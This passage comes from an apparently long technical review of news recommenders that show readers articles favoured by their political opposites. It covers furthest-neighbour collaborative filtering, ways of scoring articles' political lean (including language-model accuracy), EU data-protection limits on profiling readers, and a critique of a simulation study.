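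They also report recall, the share of the hidden films that the program found. On long lists the furthest neighbours had higher recall than the baseline, reaching 185% of it for lists of 100 films with Pearson's correlation. This result deserves little weight because the baseline's own recall rises from 0.021 for lists of 25 to 0.230 for lists of 50, then falls to 0.014 for lists of 100. The set of users changes with the length of the list, since the team counted only people with at least twice as many ratings as the list had films, but that hardly explains such a jump.

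The two programs recommended almost entirely different films. Said and colleagues took this as a sign that combining them could be useful, and suggested choosing between them at random in proportion to their precision. For ten-film lists based on the cosine, about a quarter of the recommendations would then come from the furthest neighbours. But two lists of ten films drawn at random from 9,432 would also have little overlap, sharing only about 0.01 films on average, and the team did not test random lists for comparison.

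### Asking people

Tests on old ratings penalize unusual recommendations, because a film the user would have loved but never rated counts as a miss. In *User-Centric Evaluation of a K-Furthest Neighbor Collaborative Filtering Recommender Algorithm*, Said, Fields and colleagues (2013) therefore added an online study with 132 people. The furthest-neighbour program again did worse on old ratings, but the study found no significant difference in how useful people considered the two programs' recommendations.

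This does not show that the two programs were equally useful. If half the participants judged each program, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one. Still, the result gives some reason to think that tests on old ratings exaggerate how much worse recommendations are when they are based on dissimilar users.

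The film study gives much less reason to expect that readers will find opposing news useful. The program recommended films that participants might enjoy because their opposites disliked them, whereas Dana would receive articles that her opposites like and that she would probably not enjoy. An unfamiliar film also seldom contradicts the viewer's politics.

### When everyone has the same favourites

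Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin, in *Probabilistic Neighborhood Selection in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, ran both furthest-neighbour rules on the same data. Their program predicts a rating from how far each neighbour's rating of the item lies above or below that neighbour's own average:

predicted rating = user's average + Σ w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average) / Σ|w|

where w is the similarity between the user and the neighbour. On a MovieLens dataset with 2,113 users, they measured how many films each rule's lists shared with the ordinary nearest-neighbour lists. For the dislikes rule the overlap was 1% to 3%, but for the favourites rule it was 91% to 96%. Even randomly chosen neighbours produced lists that were at least 95% the same as the nearest neighbours' lists. It hardly mattered whose favourites the program used.

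The formula is part of the explanation. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin report that the favourites of the furthest neighbours differed greatly from those of the nearest only when the formula left out the averages. Another likely cause is that the program can use only neighbours who have rated the film, so the nearest and furthest neighbours may be the same people if it has few ratings. The nearest-neighbour program also barely personalised its recommendations here, since all users' ten-film lists together contained less than 0.5% of the catalogue.

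The overlap for the favourites rule was lower but still substantial on the other two datasets, at 67% to 86% for film ratings posted on Twitter and 56% to 81% for Amazon food reviews. A news site that recommended the favourites of Dana's opposites could likewise end up showing her much the same page as before. Checking that the neighbours are dissimilar would not reveal this, so the site would have to check the politics of the articles.

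Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin proposed choosing neighbours at random, with better odds for the more similar ones. In most of their tests, this predicted people's choices better than using only the nearest or only the furthest neighbours. They attribute the gain to how errors combine in an average. Suppose a program averages the opinions of 20 neighbours whose errors are equally large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average has 52.5% of the error variance of a single neighbour. If the correlation is 0.1, this falls to 14.5%. Very similar neighbours tend to make the same mistakes, so including a few less similar ones can help. But distant neighbours predict the user's taste less well, and too many of them will cancel the gain.

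### Dissimilar users as a correction

Later researchers mostly kept the nearest neighbours and used dissimilarity to adjust their recommendations. Anelli, Trotta and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of being dissimilar in Recommendation*, subtract a penalty from the usual similarity score:

adjusted similarity = similarity − λ × dissimilarity

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Their example compares two books with *A Game of Thrones*, which 100 people have rated. All ten people who rated *A Dance with Dragons*, a later book in the same series, also rated *A Game of Thrones*. *Shroud of Eternity*, from another series, has 120 ratings, 20 of them from people who rated *A Game of Thrones*. A common measure divides the number of people who rated both books by the number who rated at least one. That gives 10/100 for the first pair and 20/200 for the second, so both books score 0.1.

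The dissimilarity is the share of people who rated the other book but not *A Game of Thrones*. It is 0 for *A Dance with Dragons* and 100/200, or 0.5, for *Shroud of Eternity*. With λ at 0.2, *A Dance with Dragons* keeps its score of 0.1 and *Shroud of Eternity* drops to 0.

The same correction works for comparing users. On book ratings from the website LibraryThing, it raised the precision of ten-item lists from 3.6% to 5.8% and increased the number of different books recommended across all users from 2,136 to 7,367. On music data from Last.fm, precision rose from 1.6% to 2.4%, but the number of different artists fell slightly. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Anelli and colleagues report only the best of the four values of λ they tried. Their measure also has little to do with opposition, since two people count as dissimilar if they have rated different things, even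 if they would agree about all of them.

Isufi and colleagues return to using actual disagreement, building one network that links similar users or items and another that links dissimilar ones. They pass ratings along both networks and add the results. They fit the weight of each network at each step to past ratings. The weights can be positive or negative, so a dissimilar user's approval can count for or against an item, depending on which better predicts the user's own ratings. A separate setting balances accuracy against diversity. They report up to seven times more diversity for a loss of as little as 1% in accuracy. Earl and colleagues later used the same kind of network calculation for political news.

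*Improving novelty and diversity of nearest-neighbors recommendation by exploiting dissimilarities* (Sánchez, Sanz-Cruzado and Bellogín, 2025) tests three ways of adding dissimilarity to a nearest-neighbour recommender. The first adjusts the weight of each near neighbour by how much that person disagrees with the user. The second calculates separate scores from similar and dissimilar users and adds them. The third makes two separate lists and merges them.

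They also tried three measures of dissimilarity. The simplest takes 1/(difference + 1) for each item that both people have rated, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. Two people who always agree score 0, while Dana and Carl, who differ by 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2 stars, score 0.75. Another multiplies this score by the share of the pair's items that both have rated, so that disagreement over a few items counts for less. The last measure is based on how often one person likes what the other dislikes.

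Adding the two scores worked best overall, but the gains were small. Sánchez and colleagues measured accuracy with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for good recommendations near the top of the list. On 20 million MovieLens ratings, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.304, and the share of the catalogue recommended rose from 4.8% to 5.4%. On Amazon ratings of CDs and vinyl records, accuracy rose from 0.068 to 0.069, but the share of the catalogue recommended fell from 37.9% to 37.1%. Merging two finished lists reduced accuracy on all four datasets.

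In light of this research, the 2012 method looks like an extreme case. A small contribution from dissimilar users can add variety with little or no loss of accuracy, and sometimes improves accuracy, whereas relying on them alone usually reduces it considerably. But accuracy here means predicting what the user will rate highly. Tuning a program this way does not lead it to show Dana a conservative article on guns unless it predicts that she will like it.

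Sánchez and colleagues tested only datasets with ratings, which they name as a main limitation. News sites usually have clicks instead, and a missing click is ambiguous. If Carl did not open the article arguing for a stricter gun law, he may have disliked the headline or never seen it. Clicks are therefore a poor basis for the dislikes rule. The favourites rule can use the articles Carl did open, but it still has to identify him as Dana's political opposite. Earl and colleagues found that computing neighbours from ratings alone did this badly for political news.

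## Placing articles and readers by their politics

To recommend articles from a reader's political opposites, a program has to estimate a stance score for each article and guess the reader's politics from the articles they have read. Errors in the scores carry over into the guess.

### Labelling the outlet

The simplest way to score an article is to copy the rating of the outlet that published it. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, the site has rated more than 2,400 sources by combining the views of its own experts with those of ordinary Americans. AllSides also scores outlets from −6 to +6 and divides that scale into five categories. An outlet at −0.99 counts as Center and one at −1 as Lean Left, so their articles get stance scores of 0 and −1, while articles from outlets at −1 and −2.99 get the same score because both outlets count as Lean Left. Many outlets are near the border between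 Center and Lean Left, where a small change in an outlet's rating can change the score of all its articles. Asking a language model to rate outlets by name is a poor substitute. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), the best of several older models gave the correct rating on a five-point scale for 51% of outlets.

Outlet labels give an article a score as soon as it appears, but they also assign the outlet's politics to non-political articles, such as recipes. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran a filter for political content on a sample of news articles with AllSides labels. The filter classed about two thirds of them as not political, and the researchers read some of these and found it was mostly right.

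Articles from the same outlet also differ in political slant. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) notes that a single label per publisher hides differences between topics and between news reports and opinion pieces. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Article-level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, found that slant varies substantially within outlets and that Facebook users favour like-minded articles even within one outlet. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, argue that outlet scores describe individual stories worst when the outlet is moderate. For example, an outlet that publishes equal numbers of articles at −1 and +1 gets a score of 0, although none of its articles has that score.

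Estimates of how often an outlet's label is wrong for its articles differ widely. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles that AllSides had individually labelled as left, center or right, and only 3% had a different label from their outlet. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, scored the slant of millions of newspaper articles from their text. Among journalists who had changed papers, the paper accounted for only 20% of the variation in slant. Some of the rest is scoring error, but much of it probably reflects real differences in slant. AllSides picks articles to represent each side of a story, so those articles are likely to be more typical of their outlets than everyday coverage is, and its three broad labels hide smaller differences.

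### Scoring the text

The alternative is to score each article by its words. Boxell and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether a Democrat or a Republican had shared an article, using about 180,000 articles that American politicians had shared on Twitter. Baly and colleagues trained a similar model, BERT, on the AllSides labels. Both teams checked how well their models worked on articles from outlets missing from the training data.

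General-purpose language models can label articles by their politics without special training. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on full articles and then on snippets averaging 77 words. Two trained researchers also labelled 60 of the snippets. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 12,000 articles from the collection by Baly and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best.

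| Labeller | Articles | Possible labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxell and colleagues' model | Familiar outlets | 2 | 83% |
| The same | New outlets | 2 | 77% |
| Baly and colleagues' model | Familiar outlets | 3 | 80% |
| The same | New outlets | 3 | 37% |
| GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Full articles | 3 | 62% |
| The same | Snippets | 3 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kennedy and colleagues) | Full articles | 3 | 48% |
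| Two trained researchers (Wang and colleagues) | Snippets | 3 | 90% and 82% |

Guessing would be right about half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. The accuracy of the model by Baly and colleagues dropped from 80% to 37% on new outlets, which shows that it had mostly learned to recognise outlets. Giving every article the most common label would have scored 42%. When the team used BERT to identify the outlet instead, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80% of articles. A model like this is most accurate for outlets whose politics a site could have looked up anyway.

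Volf and Simko found a similar weakness when a model is applied to a new kind of text. They trained a model on nine collections, which included news articles, tweets and podcast descriptions, and tested it on a tenth collection. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average score fell from 85 on the kinds of text it was trained on to 64 on the new one. They also point out that one article can support the left on one subject and the right on another, which a single label cannot record.

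The language models typically label too many articles centrist. Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels they are scored against, at least for the snippets, which Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues labeled by outlet. A moderate report from a conservative outlet counts as "right" there, so a model that correctly calls it centrist is marked wrong. The two researchers also chose "center" more often than it appeared in the outlet labels, and they rarely mistook left for right. The instructions matter too. GPT-4o scored well above the newer Claude model on articles from the same collection, but the two teams gave their models different prompts. GPT-4o also changed its label on 8 of the 60 snippets when it had to give a longer explanation. Newer models may do better.

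Some of these errors are worse for a recommender than others. For Dana, who leans liberal, labelling a conservative article centrist only removes it from the pool of opposing articles, but labelling a liberal article conservative puts it on her page as an opposing view. If a two-label model is right 77% of the time for each side and the pool is evenly split, about 23 of every 100 articles it labels conservative will be liberal.

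### Why the furthest article is about something else

A program can't reliably find an opposing article by looking for the most distant embedding, because an ordinary embedding represents everything about an article, and most of an article's words concern its subject. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, for guns, immigration, football and partisan vocabulary, and vocabulary counts for much less than subject. A liberal article on guns is then (1, 0, 0, −0.3).

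| Other article | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the liberal gun article |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, conservative | (1, 0, 0, 0.3) | 0.83 |
| Immigration, liberal | (0, 1, 0, −0.3) | 0.08 |
| Football | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.00 |
| Immigration, conservative | (0, 1, 0, 0.3) | −0.08 |

Dana should get the conservative article on guns, but it is the nearest of the four. The furthest is about immigration. On a real site with hundreds of subjects, nearly all the distant articles would be about something other than guns.

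One remedy is to train the embedding on comparisons in which the topic stays the same. Baly and colleagues did this to stop their model from recognising outlets. They sampled about 35,000 sets of three articles on one topic: a starting article a, an article p with the same lean from a different outlet, and an article n with a different lean from the same outlet as a. The model's penalty for each set was

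loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two embeddings and ε is a small margin. In words, the penalty is zero only if the article with the same lean is closer than the other one by at least the margin. If p is 3 away, n is 1 away and the margin is 1, the penalty is 3. Training moves p closer and n further away, and since the topic is the same throughout, it cannot explain the difference. This raised accuracy on new outlets from 37% to 51%. Adding information from the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers brought it to 72%.

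Another remedy is to keep several embeddings per article. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2026) use separate embeddings for content, news category, political lean, framing and sentiment. Their program predicts all five for the article a reader is likely to open next, multiplies some of them by −1 and searches for articles that match the result. If it reversed only the lean, it would search for articles on the expected subject from the other political side. But it picks which embeddings to reverse at random, so it may reverse the category and leave the lean unchanged.

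### Splitting an article into two halves

Earl and colleagues also separate an article's political lean from the rest of its content, as the first step towards what they call Constructed Political Coordinates. BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, in the article's title and description into 768 numbers. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each word, combines these into a single embedding c with 256 numbers. An encoder then compresses c to 128 numbers.

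Two decoders work from this compressed version, and each produces 128 numbers. The output of the first, D_p, should contain what predicts the article's lean, and the output of the second, D_f, should contain everything else. A classifier looks at each half and estimates the probability that the article is left, centre or right. The program learns by reducing a loss with three parts:

loss = −log C(D_p) − 1 / log C(D_f) + ½ × (c − [D_p; D_f])²

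C(D_p) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label from the political half, and C(D_f) is the same for the lean-free half. The first part of the loss is small when the political half reveals the article's lean. It is 0.11 when C(D_p) is 90% and 1.10 when it is 33%. The second part is small when the lean-free half does not reveal the lean. It is 9.5 when C(D_f) is 90% and 0.91 when it is 33%. The third part grows with the squared difference between the original embedding and [D_p; D_f], which is the two halves joined end to end. This keeps the decoders from discarding information about the article's subject.

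The second part of the loss rewards the program for making the classifier confidently wrong. A lean-free half should leave the classifier guessing, at about 33% for each label, but this part of the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label drops below that, and reaches 0.33 at 5%. If the lean-free half led the classifier to call every liberal article conservative and every conservative one liberal, the loss would be low, but anyone could recover the lean by swapping the labels. This matters most to systems that go on to use the lean-free half.

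The other weakness is that no part of the loss removes the topic from the political half. The third part also pushes it to reproduce half of the original embedding, whatever those numbers represent. Because the articles' labels come from their outlets, the political half may also partly reflect who published the article, as the results of Baly and colleagues would suggest.

### From articles to coordinates

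The program then places a reader u by averaging the political halves of the articles in her history:

W(u) = Σ p × D_p(v) / Σ p

v is an article Dana has read and p is how much she liked it, so articles she liked more count for more. Suppose the political half were a single number, −1 for liberal articles and +1 for conservative ones. If Dana's ratings are 0.9 and 0.8 for her two liberal gun articles and 0.4 for her conservative immigration article, her position is (−0.9 − 0.8 + 0.4) / 2.1, or −0.62. In the tests by Earl and colleagues, p was each simulated reader's chance of opening the article. A real site does not have this number and would have to use ratings or reading time, or count every click equally. Counting clicks equally would put Dana at −0.33.

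The reader's vector has 128 numbers. To reduce it to nine, Earl and colleagues measure how far each reader is from nine landmark readers. The landmarks are the average simulated members of nine groups that the Pew Research Center identified among Americans in 2017. They range from "solid liberals" to "core conservatives" and include the "devout and diverse", who lean left on health care and right on immigration. The distance from reader u to landmark l is

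d(u, l) = √( Σ ((W(u)ᵢ − W(l)ᵢ) / rᵢ)² )

where i runs through the 128 numbers and rᵢ is the gap between the highest and lowest landmark on number i. In words, the program takes the difference between the reader and the landmark on each number, divides it by the landmarks' range so that no single number dominates, and combines the results into a straight-line distance. The nine distances are the reader's coordinates.

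With single-number vectors and three landmarks at −1, 0 and +1, the range is 2. Dana is at −0.62, and dividing her distances from the landmarks by the range gives her the coordinates 0.19, 0.31 and 0.81. A reader at +0.62 has the same coordinates in reverse order. Earl and colleagues look for opposites by correlating readers' coordinates. In simulation, the articles they chose this way usually leaned away from what the reader had read.

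Unlike a comparison of ratings, this method can compare two people who have never read the same article, which is a large advantage in news. But reducing 128 numbers to nine distances loses information, and two readers may be equally far from every landmark in different directions. The averaging needs only outlet ratings and no knowledge of topics or political groups. Earl and colleagues say this of the whole method, but their landmarks came from Pew's groups. A Danish newspaper would need Danish landmarks, although the team hopes to find a way to choose landmarks automatically.

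### Throwing the political half away

Other researchers have separated an article's political lean from its topic to discard the lean. Earl and colleagues describe two such systems. Shivaram and colleagues trained a network to give weight to words that identify an article's topic and to ignore partisan words that recur across many topics. *A Hierarchical and Disentangling Interest Learning Framework for Unbiased and True News Recommendation* (Shoujin Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces a political embedding and a lean-free one, and passes only the second to the recommender.

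In the first worked example, Dana's recommender gave the liberal gun article a score of 1.5 and the conservative one 0.5. Without the number for partisan vocabulary, every article would have a similarity of 1 to articles on its own topic and 0 to articles on the other. Dana has read two articles on guns and one on immigration, so both new gun articles would score 2 and both new immigration articles would score 1. The recommender would then favour neither side, and the mix she saw would depend on what outlets published. If liberal outlets published eight of the day's ten gun articles, most of the gun articles on her page would probably be liberal. Earl and colleagues raise this objection, and add that an article can show its lean through the facts it includes or omits, even if its language is neutral.

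A site could combine the two approaches by using the lean-free half to find articles on subjects Dana follows and the political half to choose among them. Earl and colleagues suggest something similar as a next step. A site that uses only the lean-free half has the advantage of not needing to estimate her politics.

### What a reading history can and cannot show

Such estimates often rest on only a few articles. Earl and colleagues calculated each simulated reader's coordinates from ten articles, but their collection covers 14 topics, so the program had no articles from which to estimate a reader's position on many of them. If the stance scores of the articles a person opens have a standard deviation of 1, an average over ten articles will typically differ from that person's long-run average by about 0.3, and an average over three articles by about 0.6.

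Past recommendations also distort a reader's history. Suppose the site has shown Dana 20 liberal articles and two conservative ones, and she opened four of the liberal ones and one of the conservative ones. Her history is 80% liberal, yet she opened half of the conservative articles and only a fifth of the liberal ones. A site that records which articles it showed can correct for this.

People who read to disagree are harder to place. Suppose another liberal reader opens four liberal articles at −1 because she likes them and six conservative ones at +1 because they annoy her. Her plain average is +0.2, so the program classifies her as a mild conservative and sends her liberal articles as opposing views. If she rates the liberal articles 0.9 and the conservative ones 0.1, the average weighted by her ratings is −0.71, much closer to her actual politics. Reading time may not help, since she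 may read the annoying articles to the end. Asking readers about their political views, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but many would skip the questions.

If the political half of the embedding captured only lean, a reader who is liberal on guns and conservative on immigration would average out near zero and look like a moderate. The program can tell this reader from a moderate only if "liberal on guns" and "liberal on immigration" are different directions in the embedding. With one number for each issue, Dana's three articles average (−0.67, 0.33), whereas a reader of neutral news is at (0, 0). The topic information that the loss fails to remove is therefore useful here, and separating topic from politics perfectly would make the coordinates worse. Earl and colleagues' formula does not control how much topic information remains.

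### Political opinions in EU law

A program that works out people's politics creates sensitive data. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects political opinions alongside health and religious belief, and forbids organisations to process data that reveal such opinions unless one of a few exceptions applies. For a news site, the obvious exception is the reader's explicit consent. A company's "legitimate interests", which can justify some other kinds of profiling, are not among the exceptions.

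Calling the coordinates a guess would not avoid the ban. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can cover records of the websites a person visits if they reveal protected information, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. The regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, but these probably do not cover profiling a newspaper's own readers.

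Readers may object to having their politics estimated even when nobody else sees the estimate. Austria's postal company used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, and one man sued because he found his assigned party insulting. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

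Asking for explicit consent makes the feature opt-in, which would shrink its audience. A site could avoid profiling readers by pairing each article with an opposing one. Anyone who opened a liberal piece on guns would see a conservative one beside it, and the site would need only each article's topic and stance score. But a conservative who opened the liberal piece to argue with it would be offered an article she already agrees with.

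## Recommending from the furthest neighbourhood: tests on simulated readers

Earl and colleagues call their selection method Furthest Neighborhood in Political Coordinates. Once every reader has coordinates, the method finds Dana's political opposites and the readers most like those opposites, then recommends to her what they rated highly.

### Opposite in direction

The program finds opposites by correlating readers' coordinates, which are their distances from the landmark readers. Suppose there are three landmarks instead of nine.

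| Reader | Distance from liberal landmark | Distance from moderate landmark | Distance from conservative landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cora | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Ana and Ben have a correlation of exactly 1, although Ana is a committed liberal and Ben barely leans left. Both readers' distances rise in equal steps from left to right, and the size of the steps doesn't affect the correlation. Cora has a correlation of −1 with each of them, and so does a reader at (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), who is only just right of centre. A reader's "furthest" neighbours here are those who lean the opposite way, even if their views are not far apart.

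One advantage is that Ana's opposites can include mild conservatives as well as fierce ones, so her recommendations need not all come from the fringe. But readers near the centre are easy to misplace. If a few unusual clicks had put Ben at (0.95, 0.9, 0.85), his correlation with Ana would have changed from 1 to −1, and the program would have counted him among her opposites.

### From opposites to articles

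For each reader, the program keeps the eight most negatively correlated readers and the eight most positively correlated ones. It predicts her rating of an article with

predicted rating = h₁F × (h₂N + h₃N² + h₄N³ + h₅N⁴) × x

where x lists everyone's rating of the article, with 0 for people who have not read it. Multiplying by N replaces each reader's rating with a weighted sum of the ratings of their eight nearest neighbours, N² reaches the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. F then passes these sums from the eight opposites to the reader. The weights h₁ to h₅ set how much each step counts.

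Suppose Carl is one of Dana's opposites, with a correlation of −0.9, and Ruth is one of Carl's nearest neighbours, with a correlation of 0.8. Ruth rated an article 0.9. This path contributes −0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about −0.65, multiplied by the weights h₁ and h₂. The program fits these weights for each reader to bring its predictions close to the reader's ratings of ten set-aside articles. Those ratings are positive, so the fitted weights tend to have a negative product. With a product of −1, Dana's predicted rating would be about 0.65, and she would get the article because people on the other side liked it.

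Carl's own rating counts only if a path leads back to him, for example because he is also one of Ruth's nearest neighbours. The extra steps are useful because eight opposites with ten articles each have read at most 80 articles between them, and their neighbours add many more. Dana then receives the ten unread articles with the highest predictions.

### A thousand invented readers

The method has been tested only in simulation. The simulated readers and the articles come from *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021). They followed links on Twitter for a year to collect over 900,000 articles from 41 American outlets, then kept 40,000 political ones, with 8,000 at each stance score. Each article has its outlet's AllSides score, and classifiers assigned it one or more of 14 topics, such as guns or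 taxes. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the classifier for abortion scored 0.94 and the one for technology only 0.54.

A simulated reader is a table of 70 probabilities of opening an article, one for each combination of topic and stance. For abortion, a "solid liberal" might have a 94% chance of opening an article with a stance of −2, then 80%, 65%, 21% and 10% as the articles become more conservative. The chance of opening an article on several topics is the average for those topics. An article's headline and writing don't affect the chance that a simulated reader opens it.

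Liu and colleagues derived the tables from the same Pew survey as the nine landmark types. Since 92% of solid liberals said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, the simulation sets their favourite stance on abortion to −2. If between 41% and 60% of a type agree with a statement, its favourite stance is 0. This conversion treats the level of agreement within a group as the strength of each member's opinion. It would therefore turn a type split evenly between fierce supporters and fierce opponents of a policy into moderates, and a type whose members all mildly agree into extremists.

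The tables can represent readers whose politics vary by topic. In one example of a "devout and diverse" reader, the chance of opening a welfare article is 86% at −2 and 1% at +2, while the chance of opening an immigration article is 4.5% at −2 and 77% at +1. Liu and colleagues used such readers to compare ordinary recommenders with an "oracle" that had access to every reader's probabilities. Collaborative filtering grouped the devout and diverse with other right-leaning readers and showed them too few liberal articles on race, welfare and health care. Out of 1,000 recommendations, a recommender based on articles' words gave "country first conservatives" 113 more immigration articles at +2 than the oracle did, probably because the two sides use such distinct words for immigrants that it learned this preference quickly.

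Earl and colleagues generated 1,000 readers in the proportions Pew found, from 20% solid liberals to 5% politically disengaged "bystanders". The program offered each reader random articles from a pool of 4,000 split evenly among the five stance scores, until she had opened 20. It used ten of these to find her coordinates and neighbours, and kept the other ten to fit the weights.

### Scoring a page

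The main measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of scores would have to move to match another. Earl and colleagues calculate it separately for each topic that appears in both the reader's history and her recommendations, then average the results. One example is their sample of five recommendations for a reader of the business-friendly type "new era enterprisers".

| Topic | Scores in the history | Scores recommended | Distance |
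|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0, +1 | −2, −1 | 2.0 |
| US military | 0, +1 | −1, −1 | 1.5 |
| 2020 election | +2 | +2 | 0.0 |

For the military, half of the history has to move one point to reach −1 and the other half two points, an average of 1.5. The average over the three topics is 1.17. Three of the five articles are at −1, one is at −2 and one is at +2, so their normalised entropy, the evenness measure introduced earlier, is 0.59.

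Four of the five picks lean away from what this reader had read. The fifth, on Donald Trump's support among Black voters, comes from an outlet at +2, as does the only election article in the reader's history. One health care pick, an opinion piece on how to defeat the National Rifle Association, treats gun control as a matter of public health. The two military picks count as liberal because of who published them, though their headlines, about a pause in talks with the Taliban and American companies' share of Iraqi oil, read like ordinary news reports.

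Earl and colleagues consider an average distance between 1.5 and 2 ideal. At 1 or less, most recommendations stay on the reader's side, and well above 2 they come mainly from the far end of the other side. But the distance has no direction, so if a reader has read two articles on taxes, one at −2 and one at +2, two neutral articles are at a distance of 2 although neither opposes anything. The measure also leaves out topics the reader has never read about, so a page could consist mostly of irrelevant articles and still score well.

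### What the simulation found

The baseline was an ordinary nearest-neighbour recommender, which finds similar readers from their ratings. Averaged over all readers, switching to the furthest neighbourhood lowered the click-through rate from 0.64 to 0.41, but raised the distance from past reading from 1.00 to 1.64 and normalised entropy from 0.50 to 0.70. The table shows five of the nine types, with nearest-neighbour results first in each column.

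| Type of reader | Click-through rate | Distance from past reading | Average stance recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid liberals | 0.74 → 0.40 | 0.81 → 1.68 | −1.56 → +0.05 |
| Opportunity Democrats | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 1.52 | −1.43 → −0.46 |
| Devout and diverse | 0.42 → 0.33 | 1.42 → 1.65 | +0.45 → −0.28 |
| Country first conservatives | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.93 → 1.96 | +1.33 → −0.52 |
| Core conservatives | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.82 → 1.83 | +1.39 → −0.38 |

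Earl and colleagues count a low click-through rate as success, because it means the program found combinations of topic and stance that the reader would seldom choose. For a newspaper, the same rate would mean losing more than a third of its clicks. Because the simulation uses assumed click probabilities, the low rate shows only that the program recommended articles these simulated readers were designed to avoid.

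The method does less well on the last column than on the distances. Solid liberals got pages that averaged almost exactly 0, closer to a balanced mix than to a page of opposing articles. Opportunity Democrats still got more liberal material than conservative. They lean right on taxes and technology, where a liberal article would oppose their views, but these two topics make up only about 8% of the topic labels in the dataset. Only readers on the right typically got pages that leaned the other way. Earl and colleagues suggest that solid liberals, as the largest and most consistent type, often serve as other readers' opposites and pull everyone's recommendations slightly left.

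### What random articles would have scored

Earl and colleagues report no results for articles picked at random, but some can be calculated. Ten random articles from a pool with equal numbers at each stance score have an average normalised entropy of about 0.85, well above the 0.70 of the furthest-neighbourhood pages. The method produces more varied pages than a nearest-neighbour recommender, but less varied ones than random selection.

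Random picks would also do well on distance. If Dana has read one article on guns and it scored −2, a random gun article is 2 points away on average. The average is 1.4 if her article scored −1, and 1.2 if it scored 0. With ten articles spread over 14 topics, readers must often have read only one article on a topic, so a random page could come close to the method's average of 1.64.

The clicks give better evidence that the method differs from random selection. Averaging the click probabilities of the devout and diverse reader above, weighted by each topic's share of the dataset, gives a click-through rate of about 0.43 for random articles. The furthest-neighbourhood rate for that type was 0.33, so the program seems to have picked articles these readers were unlikely to open. The nearest-neighbour rate was 0.42, about the same as for random articles, so ordinary collaborative filtering had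 learned almost nothing about what this group wanted. This comparison rests on one example reader, and a published random baseline would show whether it holds.

### The technology articles

Earl and colleagues also ran the two-step selection with neighbours computed from ratings alone, to show that the coordinates matter. The results differed most clearly in the technology articles recommended to core conservatives.

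| Source of articles | Number of technology articles | Average stance |
|---|---|---|
| The readers' own histories | 31 | +0.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15 | +0.79 |
| Furthest neighbourhood, from ratings | 107 | −2.00 |
| Furthest neighbourhood, from coordinates | 46 | −0.91 |

All 107 articles scored −2. Earl and colleagues trace this to "market skeptic Republicans", who lean left on technology and whom the rating-based method picked as opposites far too often. The method left out four of the nine types, and almost a quarter of the opposites it found for core conservatives were also core conservatives. It also chose much the same opposites for every type of reader.

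The cause is probably that readers have read so few of the same articles. Two readers who have each opened ten of 4,000 articles will rarely have one in common. If unread articles count as ratings of 0, the correlation between two such readers is slightly below 0, and its size depends on how many articles each has read and how evenly they rated them, not on their politics. The same few readers would then have the lowest correlations with nearly everyone, and their favourites would appear on nearly every page. The number 107 fits this explanation. A pool of 4,000 should contain only about 30 technology articles at −2, so the program must have recommended the same ones repeatedly.

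The technology case is therefore good evidence that ratings are useless for finding political opposites when readers have little in common, as is normal in news. It is weaker evidence of how good the coordinates are, because almost any political information would have worked better than ratings here.

### Tests that share their labels

The simulation also favours the coordinates by using the outlets' AllSides scores to train the model that extracts each article's politics, to determine what the simulated readers opened, and to measure how far the recommendations were from their past reading. If an article's score is wrong, it is wrong in the same way at all three stages, so the results don't reveal the error. A model that only recognised outlets would pass the test. The landmark readers are also averages of the same nine types that generated the test readers.

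With these labels, a site could use a much simpler method. For each topic Dana follows, it could take her average stance and pick an article about two points away on the other side. This would put most distances near the ideal range by construction, without using neighbours. Neighbours could improve the quality of the recommendations, because an article that many conservatives chose and liked is likely to make a better case for their views than a random article with the same score. The simulation can't show this benefit, since its readers respond only to topic and stance.

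### Other ways to choose

Some researchers do use political distance directly. In *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter*, Lahoti, Garimella and Gionis (2017) placed 6,391 Twitter users on the same scale as the news sources they shared. They proposed showing people where their reading falls on this scale and letting them choose how far from that position recommendations may be. This partly answers the objection about overriding readers' choices, but only for readers who use the control.

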